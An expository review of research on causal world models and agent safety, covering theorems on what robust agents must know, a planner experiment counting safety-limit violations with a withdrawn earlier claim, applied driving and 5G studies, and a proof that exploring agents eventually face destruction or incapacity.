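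In the bridge example, posting a warning doesn't change the probability of ice, so both expected scores contain the same unknown p, and one switching point is enough to find it. If the agent instead decides whether to spray the bridge with de-icer, ice has one probability with the spray and another without it. A single switching point then gives only one equation for these two unknowns, which is not enough to find both.

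Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that the link between robustness and causal knowledge still holds when actions affect the environment. The proof in their earlier workshop paper assumes that the agent is optimal and that the observer already knows the decision's direct effects, meaning which variables it influences immediately and with what probabilities. The procedure recovers the remaining causal relations. In the de-icer case, the observer would need to know in advance what the spray does to the ice, and this kind of effect is usually unknown for an unfamiliar hazard.

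Their version for tasks that unfold over time requires less prior knowledge. It treats the agent's previous action as another environment variable, so the observer can recover how an action changes the next state and needs prior knowledge only of effects within the same time step. But the agent must respond optimally to a wider set of shifts, including interventions on its own previous action. At the time of the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan were still extending the method from optimal to nearly optimal agents.

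### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let actions change the world and hold the rules of the world fixed. Their agent has to cope with new goals instead of new environments. It sees the full state of a finite Markov decision process and receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

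|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof again relies on finding a switch in the agent's choices. The agent must visit a state s and take an action a there, n times in all. It can pursue either of two goals: that the action leads to a particular state s′ at most r times, or more than r times. As r increases, the first goal becomes easier to achieve and the second harder, so a perfect agent switches from the second to the first near the median number of successes. If it switches when r is about 30 and n is 100, the probability that a leads to s′ is about 30%.

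The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in estimating a probability of 30% is at most about 7 percentage points. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the limit is about half a percentage point, nearly five times the hazard's own probability. The theorem is therefore compatible with a policy from which the risk appears to be zero. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn the least likely transitions.

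The requirement to learn a model does not apply to short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent cares only about reaching a goal on its next step, and one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. It takes the first, and would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%, because it only needs to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such immediate goals places no limit on any individual transition probability. Such an agent could therefore perform perfectly by its own standard while its policy held no information about how dangerous an action is.

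They also tested extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So the method can work when an agent does well on average but fails in some cases, at least in a world this small.

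This theorem also has a gap, in that it assumes there are no traps, as most of the theory of exploration does. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to return to s for repeated trials.

The theorem also yields a less causal model than the one from 2024. Transition probabilities show what each action does, but generally not which of two variables influences the other when both change in the same time step. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed world without knowing this, but it needs to know once something intervenes on one of the variables from outside. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds further theorems that derive what an agent must know from how well it performs.

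### Implicit and explicit models

All these results use "has learned a model" in a weak sense. Richens and Everitt define it as informational equivalence, meaning that anyone who can examine the policy under every shift can answer any causal question about the relevant variables. The bridge agent would qualify if it just followed a table that listed its switching points in the three mixtures as 5/7, 5/9 and 5/6. Someone could calculate the probability of ice on a frosty night from that table, but no part of the agent has to calculate it, or use it to predict whether a lorry will skid. Richens and colleagues make the same reservation about their theorem, which shows that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent plans with it.

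Even in this weak sense, the claim is stronger than its best-known predecessor, the good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and Everitt point out, that theorem establishes only that some optimal controller responds in a fixed way to each state of the system, and such a controller might respond to every state identically. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, though people often cite it as proof of this.

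An implicit model could still be useful for safety if someone else extracted it. Richens and colleagues propose recovering world models from capable agents and using them to check plans, though they say this needs more scalable algorithms. Ceriscioli suggests examining which parts of its environment an agent treats as safe to manipulate.

Designers can also build the causal graph into a model from the start. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares predictors with and without a correct causal graph, trained on matched data from several interacting agents. It measures prediction errors, not accidents. When the models could observe the full state, the graph made no direct difference, and the model without it predicted equally well in unfamiliar conditions. The graph helped when part of the state was hidden, because it limited how far errors spread,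 and it also helped when the layout of the environment changed.

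## A planner tested with and without causal structure

The necessity theorem does not show whether building in a causal model makes an agent safer, and the multi-agent comparison measured prediction errors rather than harm. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) gave one planner several learned world models, some with causal structure and some without, and recorded how often it chose an action that pushed a system past a safety limit.

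Madapathi's motivating example is a software agent that changes a database. Its command is valid and does what the user asked, but it also removes a constraint that other services depend on, so the damage appears a step or two later. The experiments use small artificial systems so that Madapathi could compute the true consequences of every action, including the ones the planner rejected.

### The systems and the planner

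Each system has 10 or 20 numerical variables, and each variable depends on its causes one time step earlier:

zᵢ(t + 1) = tanh(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)) + noise.

Wᵢⱼ is the strength of variable j's influence on variable i, and is zero for most pairs. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Madapathi generated five random graphs with 10 variables (8 to 15 arrows) and two with 20 variables (56 and 66 arrows). An action sets a variable to a chosen value at the next step. Each system's training data covered 10,000 steps. At about half of them, the program set one randomly chosen variable to a random value between −1.5 and 1.5.

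The program chose these actions at random, so there was no confounding. The study instead tests the ability to predict new combinations of actions, which was the advantage in the pump and valve example.

Suppose variable 9 has a safety limit of 0.8 and two causes, variable 1 with strength 1.5 and variable 2 with strength 1. If variable 2 is zero, setting variable 1 to 1.2 has no immediate effect on variable 9, but one step later it pushes variable 9 to about tanh(1.8) = 0.95, over the limit. If the action also sets variable 2 to −1, the result is tanh(0.8) = 0.66, which is safe. A model that has learned a separate mechanism for variable 9 can predict this even if no action during training set both variables at once.

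In every system, the safety variable was the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner had to foresee indirect effects. The limit was low enough for about 30% of random actions to break it within three steps. The planner faced 300 test episodes per system, with six candidate actions in each, and worked as follows:

1. It simulated each candidate for three steps, with the action at the first step and no action afterwards.
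2. It discarded every candidate whose predicted path crossed the safety limit.
3. If none remained, it deferred, which means that it took no action.
4. Otherwise it chose the candidate with the best predicted effect on a second variable, the goal.

In a quarter of the episodes, all six candidates were unsafe, so deferring was correct. In the other episodes, at least one candidate was safe and reached the goal.

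Madapathi compared four types of world model. The causal model has a small neural network for each variable and learns which other variables feed into it, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary links. When an action sets a variable, the chosen value replaces the output of that variable's network. The other three models predict the whole next state at once. The first, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses the state into a list of learned numbers, called latent variables, and passes them with the action to a single network. The second is similar but uses a recurrent network, in the style of the Dreamer agents. The third is a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

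### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar actions

Some of the systems are harder to control safely than others, so Madapathi placed each violation rate v between two reference rates:

score = (v − v_true) / (v_none − v_true).

Here v_true is the violation rate of a planner that simulates the system's true equations, and v_none is the rate of one that assumes its action will change nothing. A planner scores 0 if it matches the first and 1 if it matches the second. In the first 10-variable system, these two planners violated the limit in 3.7% and 37.7% of episodes, and the planner with the causal model did so in 7.6%, for a score of (7.6 − 3.7) / (37.7 − 3.7), or 0.11. In the fifth system, the rates were 10.0%, 32.0% and 17.0%, in the same order, which gives 0.32. Even the planner with the true equations sometimes violates the limit, because it starts from noisy measurements and can't foresee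 random disturbances.

The table gives average scores, where lower is safer. "Pairs" are actions that set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The figures in brackets are for the same models after a correction to how they handle actions.

| World model | 10 variables, single actions | 10 variables, pairs | 20 variables, single actions | 20 variables, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
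| Causal, on observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The same without the penalty on arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VAE | 0.33 (0.31) | 0.40 (0.28) | 0.72 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.54) |
| Dreamer-style | 0.49 (0.38) | 0.48 (0.36) | 0.77 (0.53) | 0.78 (0.56) |
| Transformer | 0.45 (0.36) | 0.55 (0.37) | 0.81 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.59) |
| Causal, on latent variables | 0.68 (0.34) | 0.73 (0.28) | 0.90 (0.69) | 0.95 (0.64) |

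For single actions, the causal model's lead over the best unstructured model is too small to rely on. On the small graphs, it scored 0.25 against 0.31, with average violation rates of 14.0% and 15.1%, and was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. On the large graphs, the gap in scores was wider, at 0.41 against 0.53, but the standard error was as large as the difference, and the causal model was safer in only 4 of 6 paired runs. Most of that gap comes from one of the two large graphs, where the two reference rates are so close together (16.0% and 27.3%) that a difference of 2.5 percentage points adds 0.22 to the score. On the other large graph, the planners almost tied, at 14.9% and 15.1%.

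The evidence is better for pairs of actions. On the small graphs, the causal model scored 0.18 against 0.28 for the best unstructured model, and it was safer in 13 of 15 paired runs. The model in the second row of the table also has a separate network for each variable, but it lacks the penalty, so every network reads all the other variables. On pairs it did hardly better than the best unstructured model, with 0.27 against 0.28 on the small graphs and 0.53 against 0.54 on the large ones. This suggests that nearly all of the causal model's advantage on pairs came from learning which variables have no influence. The causal model recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs on the small graphs, and on the large ones it missed two to four arrows and added no false ones.

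The causal model also made more accurate three-step predictions than its rivals in all 396 paired comparisons, but equally accurate models were not always equally safe. With the correction for actions, the VAE and the Dreamer-style model had the same average prediction error on the small graphs (0.011), yet they scored 0.31 and 0.38. One likely reason is that the average includes all prediction errors, but only those that put a candidate on the wrong side of the limit harm the planner's results.

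The causal model reached the goal in 73% of episodes on the small graphs, where the maximum was 75%, so it did not avoid violations by refusing to act. It also needed less data. On three of the small graphs, it predicted better after 2,000 training steps than the uncorrected unstructured models did after 10,000.

### Telling every model what an action does

An unstructured model can mispredict what an action itself does or how its effects spread afterwards. To separate these two errors, Madapathi ran each model again inside what he calls a do-wrapper. The wrapper takes the model's prediction of the next state with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and runs the model forward from there. This is exactly right in these systems because an action affects other variables only from the following step on. The wrapper requires no retraining, only knowledge of which variables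 the action sets.

The wrapper lowered the score of every unstructured model, closing between 20% and about 70% of the gap to the causal model, and roughly half in most cases. The way the unstructured models received actions probably caused part of the original fault. Their input was 0 for every variable the action left alone, so an action that set a variable to 0.01 looked almost the same as no action.

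The causal model gained little from having the right rule built in. When Madapathi removed the rule and had each network learn from data to output the value an action had set, the score on the small graphs rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. In practice, an agent that knows what its actions set directly can get much of the benefit without learning a causal graph. This doesn't help when the direct effect is unknown, as with an unfamiliar chemical or an undocumented command.

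### Causal structure on the wrong variables

The main negative result is in the last row of the table, for a model with the same causal structure but on latent variables instead of the observed ones. It was the worst of the learned models, scoring 0.68 on the small graphs and 0.90 on the large ones, where the planner would have done almost as well by assuming that its actions had no effect.

The fault is in how the model applies actions. To simulate setting variable 3, it sets latent variable 3, but nothing in the training makes latent variable 3 represent observed variable 3. The training rewards the model for reproducing the logged transitions, which it can do with latent variables that mix several observed ones. On the small graphs, its one-step predictions were about as accurate as those of the unstructured models, so an ordinary prediction test would not have revealed the problem, which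 appeared when the planner simulated new actions over several steps. The do-wrapper, which applies the action to the observed variables, cut the score on the small graphs from 0.68 to 0.34.

More data made the latent causal model worse on three of the small graphs, where its score rose from 0.41 with 500 training steps to 0.59 with 10,000 (lower is better). Without the penalty on arrows, the same architecture improved from 0.39 to 0.15. This suggests that much of the poor performance came from forcing a sparse graph onto variables that had no such graph between them.

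*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) argues that without an explicit structural causal model, the effects of interventions on latent variables can't be identified. Madapathi's result shows that adding such a model isn't enough, because the latent variables must also correspond to what the agent's actions change. This is a serious obstacle for robots that work from camera images, because nobody gives them a list of the right variables.

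One further result counts against simply preferring causal graphs. Madapathi also trained models on pairs of outcomes, each showing the results of two different actions under the same random noise. With these data, a latent model without a sparse graph achieved the study's best score for single actions on the small graphs, 0.20. A simulator can produce such pairs, but a real system can't be rerun with identical noise. Madapathi did not test this model on the large graphs.

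No other planner performed nearly as well as the one given the true equations. Even when Madapathi gave the causal model the correct graph, it scored 0.24 on the small graphs and 0.34 on the large ones. Most of the remaining gap is therefore due to errors in the learned mechanisms and noise in the measurements, rather than to missing or false arrows. The planner also treats every prediction as certain, so it accepts an action whose predicted value is just below the limit, whereas a pessimistic planner would leave a margin for uncertainty.

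### The withdrawn 36-fold claim

An earlier version of the study, also from 2026, reported a much larger effect. On one 10-variable system, the causal model violated the safety limit in 0.5% of cases and a Transformer did so in 18.0%, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi reran the experiments, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

The first fault was that the model had learned no causal graph. The eight errors that the earlier version reported as a precise result were the true graph's eight arrows, all of which the model had missed. Each possible arrow started at the cut-off for inclusion, and two penalties then pushed them all below it. One of these penalties was meant to prevent loops, which can't occur when every arrow runs from one time step to the next. With no arrows left, the model's predictions depended only on the action.

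The second fault was in the test. Every candidate action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so the planner didn't have to predict any indirect effects, only that setting a variable to 2 makes it roughly 2. The unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5, while the training data contained none above 1.5. The Transformer had failed to extrapolate to larger numbers, which has little to do with causes. When Madapathi moved the limits so that all the values fell within the training range, the Transformer's violation rate dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%.

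The other two unstructured models also seemed unsafe in the original test, but only because the program compared their latent variables with the safety limit. When it used their predictions of the observed variables instead, neither caused any violations. The winning model therefore contained no causal graph, and the task didn't require one.

### How much the corrected study can support

The new test repairs both faults, and Madapathi has released the code and the results of every run. But the test is the work of one author at a small company, ThinkingDBx in Hyderabad, and he did not tune the rival models for the new task. The artificial systems also suit the causal model unusually well, because their true equations have the form it assumes, with a separate mechanism for each variable, a one-step delay and added noise, and the agent knows exactly which variables its actions set. Madapathi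 calls this the most favourable setting for the model. He tested no language models, although the database example concerns one.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* gives another reason for caution. Its 1,240 models learned from expert behaviour mixed with varying amounts of random action. Among models trained with the same amount of randomness, those with better causal graphs did not predict better under unfamiliar policies. Better graphs and better predictions occurred together across the full set of models because more randomness improved both. Deliberately corrupting the graph made predictions worse than having no graph, much as a misplaced graph did in Madapathi's latent model.

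The two studies are compatible, because Madapathi gave all his models the same random actions and found the clearest benefit from causal structure on combinations missing from the training data. Together they suggest that designers should first obtain varied interventions, and that a correct graph should then help with combinations those interventions didn't cover.

But such interventions can do harm outside a simulator, and the multi-agent paper warns against adding uniformly random actions there without a separate safety layer. Madapathi's training data came from setting variables at random, without regard to the safety limit, and his scores count only violations in later tests. His study therefore shows how a causal model can make a trained planner safer, but it doesn't show how an agent could learn that model safely.

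### Driving, navigation and mobile networks

Tests closer to real applications rarely both measure safety and compare models fairly. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that splits camera images into separate objects, predicts how each will move, and trains its policy on experience simulated by its world model. The policy network and the value network, which estimates future reward, give each object a "causality score" between 0 and 1 and give less weight to objects with low scores. Across eight tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems, STICA's average reward was 11.9, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, the best of the other agents tested.

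Safety Gym also records a cost when the agent runs into hazards, but Nishimoto and Matsubara left the costs out and compared only rewards. When they removed the attention mechanism on two tasks, the reward fell substantially. But they explain that they use "causality" to mean dependency between parts of the network's input, not in the sense of causal inference. Their pictures of the trained network show that the value network attended almost exclusively to the target that gives reward, so information that matters only for safety may be lost, as with MuZero.

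*CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) also measured reward rather than harm. Its controller learns a causal graph for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, and simulates short action sequences before acting. The graph was reasonably accurate, with an F1 score of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means no missing or false arrows. But across ten training runs, the graph's accuracy had no relation to how much more reward the full system earned than a simpler one (r = −0.15).

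This result is weak evidence against causal models because the design makes it almost inevitable. A safeguard lets the planner's advice strengthen the action that the policy already prefers, but never change it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that any difference in reward on CartPole must therefore come from another part of the system. Their experiment is more informative about when to ignore a model. On a second task, Pendulum, the finished system switched the planner off. In earlier Pendulum trials, letting a planner influence the actions lowered the return by 34 to 54 points, from about −1,235 in one condition and −1,278 in the other.

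Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, did count collisions. They used a driving policy in the CARLA simulator that often got stuck, spending 27% to 67% of its time stationary. A rule-based recovery module takes over when the car stalls, leaves the road or hits something, and tries a short manoeuvre such as reversing. They used expert knowledge to draw a causal graph of speed, steering, distances and collisions, and estimated its probabilities from driving logs. They then trained the policy further alongside the recovery module. During recoveries, the graph helped choose actions, and the policy received a larger bonus when the predicted risk of failure was lower.

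They compared four versions over 20 episodes on each of three road layouts:

| Version | Driving policy | Recovery module |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | None |
| B | Original | Tries manoeuvres in a fixed order |
| C | Trained further with the causal graph | Tries manoeuvres in a fixed order |
| D | Trained further with the causal graph | Picks the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk |

Causal training helped version C drive farther and faster than B on all three layouts, with no significant difference in collisions. But C had between 155% and 607% more collisions than A, which had no recovery module. On the straight road, A averaged 0.85 collisions per episode and C about 4. Fatima and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the recovery manoeuvres and consider the rates too high for safe deployment. Version D, which used the graph to predict risk while driving, performed much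 like C.

Even the progress may not be due to the causal graph. C's policy had up to 2,000 episodes of practice with the recovery module, while B's had none. Testing a version with the same practice but no causal graph would have separated the effect of the graph from that of practice. The researchers list this confounding among the study's limitations.

The graph's risk estimates are also ordinary conditional probabilities, P(collision | action, state), rather than estimates under do(action). They could mislead in the same way as the relief valve records if the policies that produced the logs steered in response to something the graph leaves out, such as a parked car.

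The best applied evidence comes from a 5G test network. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, counted the unsafe settings that a controller tried while learning which settings kept the network within its service limits. Engineers supplied the controller with a causal graph of 220 variables and 367 arrows. Before trying any settings, the controller combined this graph with monitoring records to estimate which were safe.

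Hammar and colleagues then removed this initial estimate to see how much it had helped. The estimate made learning about ten times as efficient and avoided most of the unsafe trials when the controller was learning to steer traffic between cells, but it made little difference when the controller was learning to allocate processors. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the graph's effect, because the estimate also draws on 168 hours of records.

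The two tasks turned out differently because the records covered the full range of settings for traffic steering, but only allocations of 0.6 to 1.0 cores for processors, where the controller could choose anything from 0.3 to 3. The graph helped the controller interpret the records, but the controller could not use it to predict what would happen at allocations that nobody had tried. It had to test some of those itself, and several tests broke the service limits.

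## The proof that exploring enough to become optimal ends in destruction or incapacity

The 5G controller broke the service limits several times, but it could stop testing once it had found settings that worked. Some agents can never stop testing, because their designers want a guarantee that they will eventually act as well as possible in any environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that in a dangerous enough world such an agent will either destroy itself or lose access to every means of doing so.

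### Optimal in the end

The proof covers far more than Markov decision processes. An environment here is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. It may never return to an earlier state, and may start to behave differently at step one million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the discounted average of its expected future rewards, so a policy that earns 0.5 on every step has a value of 0.5.

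Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the guarantee. Let V^π(h) be the value of the agent's policy π after the history h, and V*(h) the highest value that any policy could have from that point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time. It could blunder at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for example, which makes 20 blunders in the first million steps.

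Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent that has wrecked itself counts as optimal, just as it incurs no further regret under the weakened definition. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable when some mistakes are permanent. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than sublinear regret, which was already known to be impossible in worlds with traps from the "Heaven or Hell" puzzle. The newer result is that even this weaker guarantee leads to destruction.

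### A danger that stays within reach

Suppose a warehouse robot passes an unmarked switch every day, and each press of the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the robot. The robot's destruction is then "accessible infinitely often". For an event to meet this definition, there must be a recurring situation that a program can recognise (passing the switch) and a computable course of action that lasts a fixed number of steps (pressing it). Whenever the agent follows that course of action from that situation, the event must occur with at least some fixed probability ε above zero.

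The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action can bring the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this the No Heaven Assumption. Maximal rewards can occur, even infinitely often, but the agent must have no way to guarantee near-maximal reward forever. If it did, it could stop exploring because it would have nothing better to find. The agent is not told that the assumption holds.

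### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose the robot presses the switch three times without any benefit and then never presses it again. A second environment is identical to the first until the fourth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program can compute this second environment if it can compute the first, so the guarantee must hold there too. But the robot never makes the fourth press, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the second, it keeps earning 0.5 every day, although one more press would give it a value of 1. The gap stays at 0.5, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

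The robot must therefore press a fourth time. The same argument applies to the fifth press and every press after it. However many presses have failed, there is a computable environment in which the next one makes permanent maximal reward possible, and an agent that stops pressing does badly in that environment.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the general result the "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow any given computable course of action from that situation for any given number of steps m. The proof extends the argument about the switch to longer sequences by induction. If the agent makes the first m − 1 moves infinitely often, only one action remains, and the same argument applies to it.

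A weakly optimal agent has slightly more freedom. It must try everything in situations that take up a positive share of its time, but it may neglect situations that become increasingly rare.

### From endless tries to destruction

The rest of the proof is short. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, whatever happened before, the chance of surviving n tries is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

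which goes to zero as n grows. The number of tries needed depends heavily on ε:

| Chance of destruction per try | Tries until survival is no better than 50% | Tries until survival is no better than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | about 4.6 million |

An agent that keeps trying forever eventually exceeds all of these figures. By Theorem 1, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or it stops being accessible. Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for weakly optimal agents, with "accessible" restricted to situations that take up a positive share of the time.

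Since E can be any event, the theorems cover harm to others as well as to the agent. If the switch could burn down the building next door but spare the robot, that fire would also happen eventually unless it became inaccessible. For the same reason, Cohen, Catt and Hutter do not have to define destruction. They suggest that a sceptical reader could take it to mean any history after which that reader would be more than 90% likely to answer yes when asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed.

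### Three agents that never stop testing

The paper applies its result to three agents that other work had shown to be asymptotically optimal. All three are Bayesian, meaning they assign a probability to each possible environment and update these probabilities as they make observations.

Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter class it as weakly optimal. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1% to the environment in which the fourth press of the switch brings permanent reward. That probability can't fade while the agent leaves the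 switch alone, because nothing it sees counts as evidence against that environment. The agent eventually picks that environment and presses the switch. If no reward follows, it rules that environment out, but it still gives some probability to the one in which the fifth press brings reward.

BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. An untested possibility therefore eventually becomes worth testing, however unlikely it is.

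Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal if it does not become ever more farsighted. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, design it to consider exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step, Inq follows a given expedition with probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. This probability is capped at 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones, and lower values for longer ones. Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero.

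Exploring less and less often doesn't necessarily protect the agent, because it can still explore infinitely many times as its probability of exploring approaches zero. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can expect about 7 explorations in its first 1,000 steps and 14 in its first million, and the expected total grows without limit.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran approximate versions of the three agents on a ten-by-ten grid containing traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The agents explored until they fell into a trap, so in this small world destruction came within the length of an experiment.

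### A Bayesian agent that stops

AIXI is an idealised agent that also assigns probabilities to all computable environments, but it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. In light of the later theorem, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider AIXI's behaviour reasonable.

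They illustrate it with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each finite i, which is 1/4 for i = 0 and 1/12 for i = 1. Its discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, the agent can test action 1 once, keep it if it pays, and otherwise return to action 0 for good. With probability 0.25 it earns 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step and then earns 0.5 on each later step. The value of this plan is

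0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never testing, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose it tests action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100. The probability that action 1 will ever pay is now 1/103, or slightly less than 1%. Even if the agent could collect the full reward at once whenever action 1 does pay eventually, another test would be worth at most

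(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. By the same formula, a failed test at step 8 would already have stopped it.

An agent that stops testing when its true i is 1,000 will earn 0.5 forever when it could have earned 1, a permanent gap that asymptotic optimality rules out. The example contains no danger, but adding one would make each test less worthwhile. If the test at step 0 also carried a 15% chance of destroying the agent and ending its rewards, the plan's value would fall from 0.5875 to 0.499, just below that of never testing.

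One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something valuable. A child this cautious does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal.

### Why Bayes-optimality does not settle the matter

Cohen presented the result in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A reader asked why we should not simply build Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that Bayes-optimality does little to constrain how much an agent will explore, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior (a choice of starting probabilities).

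Leike and Hutter (2015) had proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, with a construction that mirrors the one in the "try everything" lemma. For any computable policy, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Their "dogmatic prior" assigns this environment a high probability. With their parameter ε set to 0.05, the agent thinks it 95% likely that deviating leads to permanent zero reward, which makes any deviation worth less than 0.05. As long as the agent expects to earn more than 0.05 per step from the policy, it keeps to it and never finds out that its belief about deviating is wrong.

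The policy in this construction could be overcautious or reckless, since an agent that fears deviating will keep following it in either case. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem in agents that also predict their own future actions. If they plan only a few steps ahead, a pessimistic forecast of their own behaviour can keep them from ever reaching the best policy.

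*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) shows the harm a bad prior can do in experiments where agents choose repeatedly between two options without knowing whether their world is safe or contains a trap. Bayesian agents that wrongly began by believing the world was mostly safe kept choosing the high-reward option with the trap, often with catastrophic results. A pessimistic agent that assigned no probability to a safe world did better in that setting. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, it gave up substantially more reward than the Bayesian agents.

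Reward-maximising agents do not always stop exploring. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes a problem with infinitely many actions and no upper limit on rewards, in which any policy that ever stops exploring is suboptimal. In one version, the best agent continues to explore half the time, forever. Whether AIXI stops exploring therefore depends on the possible gains as well as on the prior.

### How far the theorem reaches

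The theorem describes a limit, so it can't be used to predict whether an agent will last an hour or many years. "Infinitely often" is compatible with very long waits. If the robot pressed its switch only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its survival chance would not fall to 50% until day 2⁶⁹², a number with 209 digits.

No actual program fully meets the premise. Lattimore and Hutter show this for deterministic programs by describing an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses, so the agent receives no reward although 1 was always available. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change extends the argument to programs that make random choices.

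A real agent must therefore settle for a guarantee over a smaller class of environments. The agent may still be unsafe, because the "try everything" argument uses only the true environment and the variants of it in which one more try brings permanent reward. If the smaller class contains all of these, the argument still holds.

The survival argument can also apply to an agent with no guarantee of becoming optimal. Suppose an agent takes a random action 5% of the time and has four actions to choose from. It will make any particular sequence of three moves by chance about once in 512,000 attempts. If that sequence is dangerous whenever the agent makes it, the agent will not survive forever, even though this kind of exploration may never discover the best policy.

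"Incapacitated" here means only that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some course of action would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter defend the term by arguing that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction has lost a great deal of ability, since even a pen gives a person the means. They admit that the term doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

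The definition of "incapacitated" also covers cases that most people would call success. It includes a robot for which someone has removed the switch and every other hazard. It also includes a robot that gets better at handling the only hazard it faces, with a risk of 1/2 on the first try, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. This robot has about a 29% chance of surviving forever, which is possible because its risk eventually falls below any fixed ε. The theorem therefore allows for an agent that explores without end and stays safe, but only if serious harm becomes permanently out of its reach, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that this happens before the harm occurs.

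### What causal knowledge could rule out

The agent has to keep trying forever only because it takes seriously the possibility that the next press will work differently from all the earlier ones. A reader of Cohen's post objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

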